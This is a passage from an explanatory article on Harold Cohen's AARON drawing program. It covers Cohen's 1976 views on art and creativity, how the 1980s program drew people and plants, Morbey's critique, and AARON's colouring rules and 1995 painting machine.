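Cohen thought that describing the program as a model of an artist also understated what it did, because AARON made real drawings rather than simulating them. In his words, it carried out "a real, and rather extensive, part of the art-making procedure". He considered its drawings interchangeable with those made by more orthodox methods, both for the culture and for him privately. About two weeks after first seeing a drawing, he would stop being aware that a machine had made it. He could hardly regard it as his own work either, because he had no memory of making it.

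The drawings also affected Cohen. "MY world changes as a result of the program telling about it", he wrote, and in the long term the program changed too, because he rewrote it. The development he considered essential to art was therefore taking place, but it depended on him. He assumed that he would work on this one program indefinitely and never need to start a new one. He kept the name AARON for the rest of his life, but by 1979 he had completely rewritten the program three times.

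People often replied that in that case the computer was just a tool. Cohen answered that the computer required a complete rethinking of what a tool might be. He argued that a thermostat is equivalent to a biological feedback system, and that a program could potentially be equivalent to an intellectual one. This was a fair point about programs in general, but the feedback in the 1976 program operated only within a drawing. Any feedback from finished drawings to the rules went through Cohen, so the people who called the computer a tool had a reasonable argument on the question of development.

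Cohen insisted several times that these were limits of the current program, not of programs in general. A later version might use some knowledge of the world to make decisions about a drawing, or it might use its memory of earlier pictures. He did not know what difference this would make. He also would not rule out that a program could someday be an adequate model of an artist.

### The 1976 prediction

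Cohen ended with a single prediction, that no program would ever produce art unless an artist had written it and running it played a vital role in that artist's changing picture of the world. He dismissed the science-fiction idea of putting an artist's "genius" on tape and flooding the world with new work after the artist's death. He also dismissed the hope of becoming a great twentieth-century composer by writing a program to generate Bach. Both ideas, he wrote, reflect "the confusion of art with its objects".

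This is more a consequence of Cohen's definition of art than a forecast. If art is the activity through which a maker's picture of the world develops, then output that develops nobody's picture is not art, however good it looks, and no future drawing could prove him wrong.

The prediction also fits badly with Cohen's open mind about future programs. If a program one day developed its own representation of the world, it would, by his definition, be doing what artists do, even if its programmer was not an artist or had lost interest in it. The prediction excludes this case, and Cohen did not say why.

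The composer David Cope did later write a program, Emmy, that generated music in the styles of Bach, Chopin and others, as described in *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009). The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had thought traditional AI could not compose at a human level, but he changed his mind after playing through Emmy's "Chopin" mazurkas. This doesn't refute Cohen, who never said that such music would be bad. It is also unclear whether Emmy fails his test, which would depend on what running the program did for Cope's own development as a composer. Many listeners refused to judge Emmy by its music alone. Some would not listen to it at all, and others treated the pieces as computer output that could be reproduced without limit. Partly for these reasons, Cope destroyed the program's musical database in 2005, after twenty-five years of building it.

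A dead artist's program is a harder case for the 1976 standard. If AARON had made one drawing the day before Cohen died and another the day after, the two could be equally good, but only the earlier one could count as art. Cohen later joked about having a posthumous exhibition of new work. The Art Newspaper (2024) reported that plotters at the Whitney Museum made drawings in 2024 with code that Paul Cohen had rewritten. By the 1976 standard, these drawings could show how Harold Cohen's art worked, but they could not add to it.

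### Other definitions of creativity

Psychologists usually define a creative product as one that is both new and valuable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) includes AARON among the programs that at least behave as if they are creative, because their work differs from what they made before and respected galleries or record labels have accepted it. By this definition, Cohen could have made "extremely creative" his final answer, but he needed a further requirement to answer "no".

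Boden's account makes Cohen's requirement look rather strict. Boden distinguishes exploratory creativity, which finds new possibilities within a style, from transformational creativity, which changes the rules that define the style. AARON is one of the examples of exploration. But most professional artists and scientists also spend nearly all their time exploring, and according to Boden even Mozart did. If AARON was not creative because it never changed the rules of its style, a painter who works in one style for twenty years would seem not to be creative either.

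Cohen could reply that a painter's picture of the world may keep developing while the style stays the same. Boden's account partly supports him, because it holds that exploring a style is most interesting when it reveals the style's limits, which may lead someone to transform it. AARON had no memory of its previous drawings, so it could not notice, as a painter can, that a style was exhausted.

Changing the rules would not have been enough for Cohen either. Boden describes a 1991 graphics program by Karl Sims that makes random changes to its own image-making code, sometimes nesting one piece of code inside another, while people choose which images to breed from. The resulting images often look nothing like their ancestors. The program constantly changes the game, so it would count as creative by the game comparison alone. It would not meet Cohen's definition of art, because random changes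 to code do not amount to a developing picture of the world.

Some philosophers also answer no, but for a different reason. They argue that only an agent can make something creative, since otherwise a beautiful snowflake would qualify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that praise and blame for a program's work still seem to belong to its programmers. This argument rules out the AARON of 1976 without relying on Cohen's definition, but it raises a different problem, because a program could remember its drawings and revise its rules in response without being an agent who deserves credit.

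Paul Cohen (2026), in *The Trouble with Terminology*, suggests that artists who use words like "creativity" about a program should define them by what the program observably does. This removes much of the disagreement about AARON, because people with very different definitions can accept that it made new drawings without end, that many viewers accepted them as art, and that it kept nothing from one drawing to the next. Harold Cohen needed his own definition only to conclude that the program lacked what was fundamental to art, and to make his prediction.

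That definition is easier to apply to programs than to people. Anyone who can read AARON's code can check whether a drawing has changed the program's representation of its world. With a painter, viewers have to infer the change from the paintings, and Cohen warned in the same 1976 paper that they cannot tell from finished objects what behaviour produced them.

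## The 1980s program that drew people and plants

By 1987 AARON could draw people in gardens, standing among trees and shrubs that partly hid them. Cohen (1988) explained the method to a conference of artificial intelligence researchers in *How to Draw Three People in a Botanical Garden*. The program's move to drawing recognisable things was an unplanned result of his attempt in 1980 to get more variety from its abstract shapes.

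For most of the 1970s, Cohen had expected the program to improve as he added basic abilities, such as telling closed forms from open ones. In 1995 he recalled that by 1980 he had stopped finding new abilities to add. He began to suspect that the human mind relies on only a few and is remarkable mainly for how it combines them. He also accepted, somewhat reluctantly, that people develop these abilities by living in the real world, and AARON had no information about that world.

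### Drawing around a scribble

Cohen looked for ideas in young children's scribbling. At a certain stage, a child's round-and-round scribble drifts outwards and becomes a line that encloses the rest. Cohen believed that it is about then that children first realise their marks can stand for something. He also found the geometry baffling, because the scribble influences the shape of the outer line without fully determining it.

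His attempts to simulate this behaviour failed, but they led him to a simpler two-step procedure. AARON first constructed an inner shape, called the core figure, and then steered its pen around it.

While he was working on this, a colleague asked whether AARON could make a "realistic" drawing of, for example, an animal. Cohen had never drawn animals and had little idea what they looked like. He knew enough to have the program construct a stick figure, which he considered a diagram of an animal rather than a picture. Then he had AARON draw around the stick figure as a child draws around a scribble. The results looked startlingly like the rock drawings of the San people of southern Africa, whom he called Bushmen. When he added some information about the bulk of the animal's body, the drawings looked more like the cave art of northern Europe.

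Only the hidden core had changed, yet the style was clearly different. Cohen suggested that style might depend less on an artist's handwriting than on what the artist believes to be important. This is a reasonable conclusion for AARON, since he had changed one thing and could see the effect. Morbey (1993) reports in *AARON* that he also attributed the difference between the two ancient traditions to what each culture thought worth representing. The experiment is weak evidence for that claim, because a program can reproduce the look of a picture for reasons unrelated to why people drew it that way.

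In his RAND Corporation paper *On the Modelling of Creative Behavior*, Cohen (1981) treated such drawings as the product of a primitive internal model of objects and a "representational technology" for getting that model onto paper.

In the 1970s, the exact shape of a closed form emerged as the program steered the line. In the 1980s, a core figure gave the program a rough version of the shape, in a definite place and position, before the pen moved. Cohen wrote that AARON now had, for the first time, "some concept of what it was to draw" before it began. The word "concept" overstates what was a set of stored lines, but those lines let the program settle a figure's size and pose in advance, which was useful because it could not erase.

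Core figures also produced complicated outlines from simple instructions. A Y-shaped core, for example, produced an outline with three lobes, although no rule described such a shape. Cohen called this "a veritable free lunch", and from then on AARON made all its closed forms this way.

### How people got into the drawings

Cohen then dropped the animals. He did not think his research needed pictures of real objects, and such pictures did not fit his own history as an artist. Even without the animals, the new shapes looked more and more like solid things, which seemed to need a space to exist in. He gave up the rule against overlapping and let nearer forms hide parts of those behind them. By 1984 the drawings no longer resembled rock art, and he felt he could no longer avoid specifying in the program what was in the space.

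In 1985 Cohen described the Statue of Liberty in enough detail for AARON to draw it for an exhibition about images of the statue. The statue was a convenient subject because the program did not need information about legs or feet. By the next year it had information about both, and about posture, and it drew a series of athletes. According to Morbey, Cohen felt that the athletes lacked a setting, so he added rules for plants. In August 1986 the Los Angeles Times reported that he had spent the past year adding rules for people, rocks, trees and other things.

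Cohen explained this drift by saying that every system has its own logic, which can lead an investigator somewhere he did not want to go. But Cohen still made the decisions. AARON could not detect that its shapes had begun to look like objects.

### Five kinds of knowledge

Cohen wanted to find out what an artist has to know about the world to make a plausible picture of it, even if the picture is not accurate or complete. The 1988 paper opens with an invented twelfth-century monk, Brother Giorgio, who has to draw a kangaroo for a map. Giorgio has heard that it is a large ratlike creature with a pouch and a very thick tail, so he draws that. A traveller then tells him that the animal stands upright and that the pouch is part of its belly. Giorgio makes the changes, and the result is close enough. AARON had even less to work from than Giorgio, because it had never seen anything, and telling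 it that a kangaroo looks a bit like a rat would not have helped.

Cohen concluded that someone who knows how to make pictures can manage with almost any amount of information about the subject. He therefore gave AARON information about only a few kinds of things, and very little of it concerned their appearance. He divided this information into five levels.

| Kind of knowledge | What it covers | For a person |
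|---|---|---|
| Declarative | The parts of a thing | A head, a torso, two arms and two legs |
| Exemplary | Typical dimensions | The usual length of an arm |
| Structural | Where the joints are | Wrist, elbow and shoulder |
| Functional | The legal movements at each joint | How far an elbow can bend |
| Knowledge of behaviour | How the whole figure acts | Keeping its balance and making gestures |

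A drawing begins with the choice of a pictorial "class", which lists the elements the drawing may contain and their order from front to back. The class might specify "some" people, meaning any number from zero to four. AARON breaks each entry into parts, and those into smaller parts, until it reaches procedures that can draw them. One procedure only draws hands when called on. The program works out each entry fully before moving to the next, without information about what later entries will require. If something the class specifies doesn't suit the current state of the drawing, AARON can override it.

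To draw a person with a large head and long arms, with the right arm held out horizontally and the hand pointing, AARON looked up typical dimensions in a table and adjusted the head and arms. It then found the joints and checked how far each could move. A figure with every joint in a legal position could still be falling over, so AARON also needed rules for balance and gesture. In the version Cohen began using in 1988, posture depended mainly on where the torso's centre of gravity was relative to the feet. If it was in front of them, the figure seemed to be moving.

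### From stick figure to outline

All this information produced a stick figure, which determined the pose. In the 1985–86 version, AARON stored each body part as an array of points, starting from the joint where the part attached. The hand started at the wrist and the forearm at the elbow, so the program could build a body by positioning one part after another.

AARON next thickens the stick figure into a framework by adding lines that correspond loosely to muscles and bones. The single line across the hips, for example, becomes a simple pelvis. These lines give the figure enough bulk in any posture and from any viewpoint, but they do not represent the surface of the body.

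The framework is the core figure, and AARON now draws around it. The program keeps a grid record of the drawing and marks every cell that contains part of the core. It then finds a path around the marked cells with what Cohen called a simple maze-running procedure. The pen follows the path freehand, as it did in the 1970s, checking its position and correcting its course.

AARON draws some parts more carefully than others. It draws a thigh loosely, at some distance from the core and with relatively few checks, but it stays close to the core of a hand and checks often, because a hand drawn as loosely as a thigh would look like a mitten. The program also adjusts its checks and corrections to the size of the part relative to the whole picture. Where the core bends sharply inward, special rules let the outline fold over itself, as contours do in Manet's figure drawings.

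AARON draws the nearest parts first. When it completes an outline, it marks the cells inside as taken, so no later line can pass through them. A tree behind a person therefore stops at the person's edge.

### Plants, and people's feet

AARON had no stored description of any particular plant. It generated all its plants from the same few variables, including the branching pattern, the thickness of each limb relative to its length and branching level, how the leaves clustered, and the plant's overall size. Changing these gave Cohen anything from "a quasi-daisy to a quasi-oak-tree". The method produced great variety from very little information, but AARON had no way to draw an oak specifically.

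Deciding where things should go was harder. Cohen at first assumed that he could keep the simplest rule from the 1970s, which was to put a thing wherever there was space for it. He saw no reason to think three people in the open were more plausible than five hiding in the foliage. But in the early drawings, people too often stood on one another's feet.

The program had searched for empty space on the sheet rather than on the ground where the figures stood. Two figures can overlap in a picture and look natural if one is standing further back, but if their feet are in the same place, they are occupying the same spot.

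Cohen solved the problem by giving AARON a floor plan of the scene. The program first finds room for a figure on the sheet and works out where on the ground the figure would be standing. It adjusts that position if necessary, then converts it back to a position on the sheet. It uses perspective only to place the feet and set the figure's height. Cohen considered this a crude version of what artists do when they sketch, since they plan the flat page and the imagined space together.

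### Figures in three dimensions

The figures were still flat, like cutouts standing in a space. When AARON drew a seated person from the front, it shortened the thighs because it had the information that artists draw them that way. It did not construct the body in three dimensions and calculate how short the thighs would look.

Cohen did not see this as a defect. He guessed that 95% of images ever made were made with almost no interest in how light reflects from surfaces. He had also come to dislike the Renaissance perspective used in computer graphics, which he called Eurocentric. But his flat figures could not hold an arm across the body or a hand in front of the face, and he wanted such overlaps for a simpler kind of portrait that AARON might one day colour.

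For the new version, Cohen measured points on large medical illustrations of the skeleton and gave each point three coordinates. AARON in effect became two programs, one that posed figures in an imaginary three-dimensional world and another that drew that world on a flat surface from a particular viewpoint. The points were joints, muscle attachments and other places inside the body, so AARON still had no information about surfaces.

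This made it difficult to work out which parts of the body hid others, because the standard methods in computer graphics need surfaces. Cohen wrote an extensive set of rules instead. One of his examples, deliberately simplified, applies to a figure roughly facing the viewer. If the left wrist is closer to the viewer than the elbow, the elbow is closer than the shoulder, and the arm reaches across the body below shoulder height, then the arm hides the torso and AARON has to draw the arm first. Hands move more than any other part, so the program could infer a great deal from the position of the arms.

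### Size, structure and a problem with boxes

The 1988 program had about 14,000 lines of C code and took up almost half a megabyte when compiled. A drawing took about an hour of processor time on a MicroVAX II, a minicomputer from the Digital Equipment Corporation.

The later versions of AARON were object-oriented, which means that the code for a kind of thing, such as a hand, stays together with the information about it. AARON had previously been a production system, and in a 1982 talk Cohen complained that such systems split the knowledge of how to do something between the rule that calls for an action and the routine that performs it. In the same talk he said he had put the first AARON aside and started on a successor, but in 1988 he described the changes as developmental rather than radical. The part that controlled the character of the line had changed little since the earliest versions,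 but most of the rest was new.

Drawing around a core works well for heads, limbs and anything else that is blob-shaped or has a strong axis, but it does not work for boxes. When we look at a cube from one corner, we see strong edges inside the outline as well as around it, and AARON's method produced only the outline. More facts about boxes would not have helped. Cohen compared the program to a young child, who has to develop a new way of drawing before adding the sides to a picture of a house. Children eventually do this themselves, whereas Cohen had to program the new method into AARON.

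### The expert's system

This led Cohen to think that the usual separation between specialist and programmer was a fundamental limitation of expert systems, because the knowledge AARON needed depended on how it drew. Information about wrists, for example, was useful only in a form that suited the program's way of drawing them. He doubted that two people could build a system that made high-quality art. He was generalising from his own project alone, and did not compare it with a close partnership between an artist and a programmer.

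Cohen called AARON an "expert's system" to reflect what he learned from the program, and he described his relationship with it as "increasingly symbiotic". AARON could not have become so sophisticated without his developing understanding of art, and he thought this understanding would have developed differently if he had not seen AARON put it into practice. For example, he had told the program to put things "where" there was space, and when it drew people standing on one another's feet, he saw that the word had two meanings. The symbiosis was lopsided, though, because AARON still learned nothing from its drawings.

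AARON had no mechanism for receiving instructions, so nobody could ask it for two women under a tree. The program determined how many people to include, how they stood, what grew around them and where everything went, which gave it more autonomy within a drawing than it had in 1979. All of its knowledge still came from Cohen, who had supplied the lists of parts, the typical dimensions, the limits on movement and the classes of picture.

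Cohen's taste also influenced the drawings, although he had given AARON no principles of harmony or balance in composition. He argued that since the drawings were aesthetically satisfactory without such principles, one should question whether art depends on them. This argument is too hasty, because Cohen was an experienced painter who had spent fifteen years looking at the results and changing the program, so his sense of harmony could have shaped it without becoming a rule. He came close to conceding this when he assumed that AARON's consistent look reflected consistent patterns in his own decisions, and he expected a similar program by someone else to have a different aesthetic.

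### A thousand drawings at the Tate

When Cohen delivered *How to Draw Three People in a Botanical Garden* as a talk, he replaced the printed ending. He told the audience that AARON also met the formal requirements of an ordinary expert system, including higher productivity. At one exhibition at the Tate Gallery in London, the program had made a thousand original drawings, and he had sold them for twenty-five dollars each.

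This was almost certainly the 1983 exhibition, two years before AARON drew its first people. Newby (2022), in *Untitled Computer Drawing*, describes an abstract drawing from that show. Cohen had installed four drawing machines, which together could make about twelve drawings an hour. The Computer History Museum's *Can Computers Create?* reports a heated debate about whether the artist was AARON or Cohen.

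In the catalogue, Cohen left visitors to judge what the large number of drawings meant, but added that a thousand drawings would not deserve attention unless each one did. In the 1988 talk he said more bluntly that ten drawings would do as well as a thousand, provided they were wonderful and making them had increased their maker's understanding. Expert systems make non-experts more productive, but he wanted one that made the expert more creative. By this standard, the important result of the Tate exhibition would be whatever Cohen or his audience learned from it, and he did not say what that was.

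### Morbey's critique

Cohen complained in 1995 that few art writers were willing to deal with the technology in his work. In a 1993 article in a Canadian art history journal, Morbey had examined the assumptions behind that technology and concluded that AARON was "a male drawing machine".

Some of Morbey's evidence concerns the program's name, since Aaron was Cohen's Hebrew name. The main argument is about knowledge and draws on Evelyn Fox Keller, a physicist and feminist critic of science. Keller had argued that modern science developed alongside a belief that reason, objectivity and mind are masculine, while feeling, subjectivity and nature are feminine. Such a belief can shape science whether or not it is true. Morbey argues that computer science inherited a preference for abstract, linear and hierarchical knowledge, and that Cohen absorbed this preference when he learned artificial intelligence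 at Stanford. That approach breaks a subject into small facts and rules and leaves out the everyday social life in which people use what they know. In Morbey's view, AARON treats drawing the same way and presents the result as neutral.

The critique is most convincing as an objection to Cohen's claims about people in general, and that objection doesn't depend on a program having a gender. He took the success of the 1970s drawings as a sign that all human beings share "a single cognitive architecture", and that this matters more than experience in making pictures understandable. But the viewers he described were mainly visitors to Western art museums, and he had chosen AARON's basic abilities largely by intuition. Once in a program, such choices can easily pass for facts about the human mind, because the program always applies them. The knowledge Cohen added in the 1980s strengthens the objection.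 AARON's table of typical dimensions required somebody to decide what a typical body is, and Cohen did not explain whose proportions he used. The people AARON drew have joints and good balance, but no occupations, relationships or reasons for being in a garden.

The word "male" is much harder to defend. Keller criticised the association of reason with men, and calling a program male because it works by rules comes close to accepting that association. Morbey does not identify anything in the drawings that a woman's program would have done differently. Cohen's use of his own name suggests that he identified with AARON, but it is little evidence of how AARON draws. Morbey tells the program's history as the biography of a boy, from his toddler years to his late teens, to play on the idea that a program can imitate a person. Cohen calls AARON "it" in his papers, so some of the maleness comes from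 Morbey's critique.

The 1980s program broke pictures down hierarchically, but it could override its own starting plan, and Cohen said he had patched its predecessor with "string and masking tape", so the description of AARON as a model of orderly rationalism is only partly accurate. Morbey also assigns AARON to "strong AI", the philosopher John Searle's term for the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things. Cohen had warned in 1982 against confusing programs with people, and in 1995 he denied that AARON proved machines could think.

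Cohen paid some attention to culture, as his dislike of Eurocentric perspective shows, but avoiding one European convention did not make his other rules universal. He expected another author's program to have a different identity, which supports Morbey on this point. AARON is good evidence of how Cohen thought pictures work, but any claim about everyone else needs evidence from other people's drawings. Morbey wanted critics of computer art to develop new criteria that allowed for social context and more than one way of knowing. Cohen could have rebuilt AARON in response to such criticism, but the program could not question the assumptions he had given it.

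## Colouring by rules and the painting machines

By the mid-1980s AARON made every decision in a drawing but did not colour it. Cohen added the colour himself, with dyes on paper or oil paint on canvas, and turned about half a dozen drawings into murals. The program could produce drawings endlessly, and he felt that he was working for it because he had to colour each one he wanted in colour. In his 1995 essay, Cohen wrote that by 1986 this had begun to seem inappropriate, since a program smart enough to make the drawings ought to be able to colour them.

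Colour was the only large group of decisions in a picture that Harold Cohen still made himself, and it was the one he cared about most. In a conversation recorded in *The Robotic Artist* (Cohen and Cohen, 1995), he told the photographer Becky Cohen that colour had absorbed him so completely in the 1960s that he was "literally pushing drawing off the edge of the canvas". He had set colour aside because the computers of the time could not handle it, and by 1989 he doubted he would ever get back to it. The Computer Museum's *AARON, the Robotic Artist Premieres in Color* (1995) quotes him asking that year, "How can I possibly teach it to color before I die?"

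### Putting off the problem

Cohen did not know how to start on colouring, so he worked on related problems. He thought a dense garden full of people would be too complex for a first attempt and wanted a simple portrait, from about the waist up, with fewer shapes. This was one reason he built the three-dimensional figures of 1988. By the end of 1990 he had a prototype painting machine, a small robot arm on a large plotter, but AARON still could not colour, so the machine made only a few black-and-white brush drawings.

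In 1991 Cohen stopped AARON from drawing a complete outline around every body part, which had made a shoulder look like a border between two countries. Then, as his friend the poet Jerome Rothenberg approached sixty, Cohen spent almost two months giving AARON enough information about faces to produce a likeness of him for the cover of a commemorative book. He did not enjoy the fine-tuning, which he compared to playing with a police identikit. He began serious work on colour in the second half of 1992, and admitted that by then he had few excuses left for putting it off.

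Procrastination only partly explains the delay. A program needs instructions, and Cohen found that he could not describe what he did with colour. Colour theory covered how to measure colours and how people perceive them, but offered very little on how to use them. The work of Josef Albers, the painter of nested squares, was one exception, but Cohen thought its lessons applied only to nested squares. An apple green that works in a square band has a different effect on a face. English also has hardly any words for describing a whole colour scheme, though it has words for comparing two colours. The Computer Museum compared Cohen's task to telling someone over the phone to "use this bright red".

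### A painter's eyes and a program's memory

Cohen had also assumed that a program would have to colour the way an expert painter does, a natural assumption after his two years among the builders of expert systems at Stanford. In his 2009 talk, he said he had lost two frustrating years to this assumption.

A painter puts down a colour, looks at it and adjusts. Cohen thought painters work this way because their eyes are very sensitive to how colours affect one another, but they have almost no colour imagination, by which he meant the ability to hold a complete and stable colour scheme in the mind. He doubted that any painter had ever imagined a detailed colour scheme for a painting and then written it down for someone else to carry out.

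AARON, by contrast, could not see the effect of putting a red next to a green, so it had no basis for adjusting its colours. But it could store a colour for every shape in a picture and keep the whole scheme unchanged. It could therefore choose all the colours before painting began, provided that Cohen could tell it how to organise them.

Cohen generalised about painters from experience and offered no experiments as support. People who design murals and tapestries do plan colour in advance, though usually with a coloured sketch that they can judge by eye. Even if he exaggerated how badly people imagine colour, his conclusion about AARON holds, because the program cannot see and so cannot adjust colour by eye. In a 2002 talk in Tokyo, excerpted by the Digital Art Museum (DAM), he blamed a "human-referenced wall" for keeping AARON away from colour for so long.

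He did not always explain the breakthrough this way. In the essay he finished in October 1994, when the work was still recent, he credited a fact about brightness. Franz's *Exploring the Code of Creativity* partly credits Lisp, a programming language long popular in AI research. Cohen had written AARON in another language, C, and Franz quotes his conclusion that colour "wasn't going to happen in C". Franz sells Lisp software, so it had a commercial interest in this version, though AARON was running in Lisp by 1995. The explanations are broadly compatible. AARON needed a complete plan because it could not see, and brightness gave Cohen something to put in the plan.

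### Brightness first

A colour has three basic properties. Hue is its place on the spectrum, such as red or blue. Purity, also called saturation, is its distance from grey. Brightness is how light or dark it is. Cohen had told his painting students for years that brightness matters most, but he could not say why he took so long to apply this to AARON.

His reason was that the eye mainly detects brightness. Black-and-white photographs support this, since people can still tell a face from the wall behind it without any hue. A red shape on a green background of the same brightness is harder to make out, because only the difference in hue marks its edge.

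This gave Cohen a rule he could write even though he couldn't describe a colour scheme. AARON would control how light or dark things were and choose hues more or less at random. By the end of 1992 he considered it "a modestly able colorist" on the screen, and he thought the results had a simple authority because the program dealt almost exclusively with brightness.

He then made the rules more complex, so that AARON could choose "color chords". All possible colours can be arranged in a solid whose dimensions are hue, purity and brightness. A chord is a set of colours with a particular spatial relationship in that solid, such as being close together or widely spread. Every colour in a chord also had to stay reasonably vivid when AARON made it lighter or darker.

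Other rules depended on what a shape represented. Faces had a short list of permitted colours, while sweaters and backgrounds could be any colour that suited the picture as a whole. If AARON coloured a sweater red, it would probably not use red for the background.

Cohen's essay describes the principles rather than the code, so the numbers in this example are made up. Suppose AARON has drawn a woman in a sweater in front of a plain wall. Brightness runs from 0 for black to 10 for white, and shapes that touch must differ by at least 2. AARON picks a light brown with a brightness of 7 for the face and a red with a brightness of 4 for the sweater, and the wall touches both.

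| Possible wall colour | Brightness | Difference from face | Difference from sweater | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark red | 1 | 6 | 3 | Repeats the sweater's hue |
| Blue-green | 4 | 3 | 0 | Sweater's edge is too weak |
| Pale blue | 8 | 1 | 4 | Face's edge is too weak |
| Dark blue | 2 | 5 | 2 | Accepted |

The brightness rule excludes the blue-green, which a rule based on hue alone might have chosen because it contrasts strongly with red. The requirement for vividness then favours a pure dark blue over a greyish one. AARON can do this without seeing the picture, because it only has to compare stored numbers.

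The actual rules left more to chance. *The AARON demo*, from the University of Sussex, describes a version that picked colours at random from tightly defined ranges, much as the 1970s program had chosen the proportions of its shapes. The rules sometimes produced odd combinations. McNeil, in *Harold Cohen's AARON*, describes a tomato red inside a cherry-red frame and considers such pairings characteristic of the program.

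Some rules enforced Cohen's taste. He told Becky Cohen that AARON would never paint a face green because it "doesn't believe that faces can be green", which meant that green was not on its list of colours for faces. German Expressionist painters had used such colours on faces decades earlier, and Cohen mentioned their work in his essay. The restriction was reasonable for the portraits he wanted, but the program could not revise it.

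By the summer of 1993 Cohen was relying on AARON's colours for his own canvases. Previously his assistant had enlarged a drawing from a slide of a black-and-white print, and he had worked out the colours as he painted. Now she worked from a slide of AARON's coloured image on the screen, which gave him a colour sketch to follow for the first time. He kept some of the program's colour schemes almost unchanged and altered others a good deal, "which is not to say that it necessarily got better".

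### Filling a shape with a wet brush

Cohen did not much like electronic images. He wanted large pictures on paper that would last, so he needed a machine that could paint. That meant working out how to fill in a shape with a brush, which he called the most difficult single problem he had faced in twenty years of programming.

Colouring the drawing on the screen was easy. AARON's grid record of the drawing now had 1,280 by 1,024 cells, about 1.3 million in all. The computer went through the grid row by row, used each cell's code to look up the colour of that part of the picture, and coloured the cell.

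A brush cannot sensibly work like that. When one leaf crosses in front of another and divides it in two, the split makes no difference on the screen, because cells on both sides carry the same code. A painting program has to identify the two separate patches of the rear leaf, paint both the same colour and avoid the leaf between them. An ordinary potted plant contains dozens of patches, some long and thin, some lobed and some with holes in them.

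AARON also had to plan the brush's route through each patch, because a join would show if one edge dried while the brush worked elsewhere. Cohen therefore wanted the program to keep a wet edge moving forward as far as possible. The strokes also had to make each patch look like part of a leaf rather than an isolated shape. He tried several methods that worked on most shapes but failed on the rest. He had allowed two or three weeks for the problem and spent most of a year on it. The solution extended methods AARON had used since the beginning.

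### The painting machine in Boston

The finished machine went on show at the Computer Museum in Boston on 1 April 1995. It was a small robot arm that travelled over an eight-by-six-foot table. According to the Computer History Museum's *Into the Archives* (2017), the television programme *Today* recorded its first painting live on 31 March.

AARON ran on a Silicon Graphics workstation. It completed the drawing first, then chose the colours and worked out the brush's paths. It saved all this as a file of instructions, which also specified the dye mixture for each area and the brush size. A second computer, an ordinary PC, read the file, scaled everything up to the size of the paper and controlled the arm. The machine picked up a cup, held it under a bottle and worked the tap to release the dye. It repeated this for any other dyes in the mixture, put the cup in a holder, chose a brush and began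 to paint. The museum predicted that a picture of about twenty-five square feet would take three or four hours.

Cohen would have preferred oil paint, which he considered the most beautiful medium. But its effect depends on the thickness of the paint, and he doubted that any robot of the time could control that. He chose fifteen Procion fabric dyes instead, because he had used them on paper for years and they did not fade.

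Cohen had hoped to convert AARON's screen colours into dye mixtures, but screens and dyes mix colour differently. A screen adds coloured light together, so red and green make yellow. Dyes filter light out, so in a mixture of red and green dye, each removes part of the light the other would reflect, and the result is a dirty brown. He therefore could not simply replace each quantity of red light with the same quantity of red dye. Many screen colours had no matching dye mixture, because dye on paper can never be as bright as a glowing screen. He managed to translate only about half of AARON's colours.

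A dye that was a vivid forest green in the pot could dry on the paper as a dull green with yellow outlines. The fifteen colours were also unevenly spread along the spectrum, so some regions offered much more choice than others. Cohen gave up on conversion and started a new version of the colouring program based directly on the dyes. In March 1995 he was still collecting information about how they behaved and modifying them to behave better. He had to do this himself, because AARON could not detect that a green had dried badly and correct the recipe.

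### Whose hand and whose decision

In October 1994, while he was still preparing the machine, Cohen suggested that it would soon produce the first work of art fully generated and executed by a machine. He may have been right about paintings in colour, but plotters had been drawing computer-generated pictures since the 1960s, and his own machine had done so at La Jolla in 1972.

The machine in Boston had a great deal of physical independence, since it could mix dyes and complete a painting by itself. This is separate from independence of decision, which is about who determines what the painting will look like. In 1993 AARON had chosen colours for canvases that Cohen painted, so it had some independence of decision but no physical independence. A machine that copied the same portrait all day would have physical independence but no independence of decision.

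In Boston AARON determined the composition and colours of each picture, but not which picture to paint. It composed images overnight, and the museum planned for Cohen to look through them each morning and choose one for the day. Cohen had rejected the other pictures before visitors arrived, so they saw only a machine making a painting by itself.

In a 1996 article, Boden gave two reasons for hesitating to give Cohen all the credit: he could not predict what AARON would do, and the machine physically produced the paintings. The first reason is better than the second, because AARON would have been responsible for just as many of the decisions if Cohen had painted the same images by hand.

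Cohen told Becky Cohen that "autonomous" is a relative term and that there were still many things AARON did not take responsibility for. He never intervened in an individual drawing, but he changed the program if its drawings began to go in a direction he disliked.

Cohen had long wanted people to be unable to distinguish AARON's pictures from human work. By 1995 he wanted them to look as if an intelligence had made them, but not necessarily a human one. He hoped viewers would find them as foreign as European artists had found African sculpture at the end of the nineteenth century. This aim suited a program that coloured without seeing, although limiting faces to a list of permitted colours was not an obvious way to make a picture look alien.

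### A robot washing its cups

Visitors were delighted when the machine dispensed its own colours, and even more so when it washed its cups. Cohen recalled in 2009 that they were "largely indifferent to the images it was making". He gave no figures, and visitors may have cared more about the paintings than they told him. But the Computer Arts Society reports that people asked for pictures of the machines, and Cohen had seen visitors fuss over the turtle in the 1970s.

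The robot washed its cups because leftover dye would have spoiled the next mixture. This was also the easiest part of the process to enjoy, because anyone could see what the robot was doing and whether it had succeeded, whereas nobody could see AARON reject a background colour. Washing the cups made the machine seem more independent than anything else it did, but it had no effect on what AARON chose to paint.

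According to the Computer Arts Society, Cohen disliked people calling AARON a robot artist because he thought its physical existence was irrelevant. He was partly responsible for the confusion, since the Boston exhibition was called *The Robotic Artist* and he had built the machine to show audiences the process as well as the results. He retired the machine because it distracted people from the program and had involved him in engineering problems he never solved to his satisfaction.

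### Printing, and pictures without outlines

Cohen replaced the machine with a wide-format printer, which could make large colour prints directly from AARON's files. DAM dates his use of these printers to 2002. By his own account, Cohen kept the colouring rules for another five years before abandoning them in 2006, which suggests he switched to the printer in about 2001. In the Tokyo talk he said two large prints had been hanging in an art museum in San Diego since the summer, "untouched by human hand other than the framer's".

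A printer is much less entertaining than a robot, but AARON still made all the decisions it had made before the change. Cohen no longer had to plan brushstrokes or mix dyes, so he could concentrate on colour. In the same talk, he said that AARON had become in many ways a better and more vigorous colourist than he had ever been.

He also removed the black outlines. AARON usually drew first and coloured afterwards, and when every shape had a black outline, viewers could tell neighbouring shapes apart mainly by the lines. Cohen had told Becky Cohen that he wanted colour to be the "central organizing principle" of a picture instead of "a decorative afterthought". Without outlines, neighbouring areas of similar brightness could merge, so the colours had to define the shapes as well as fill them. AARON still needed the boundaries internally to determine where each colour stopped.

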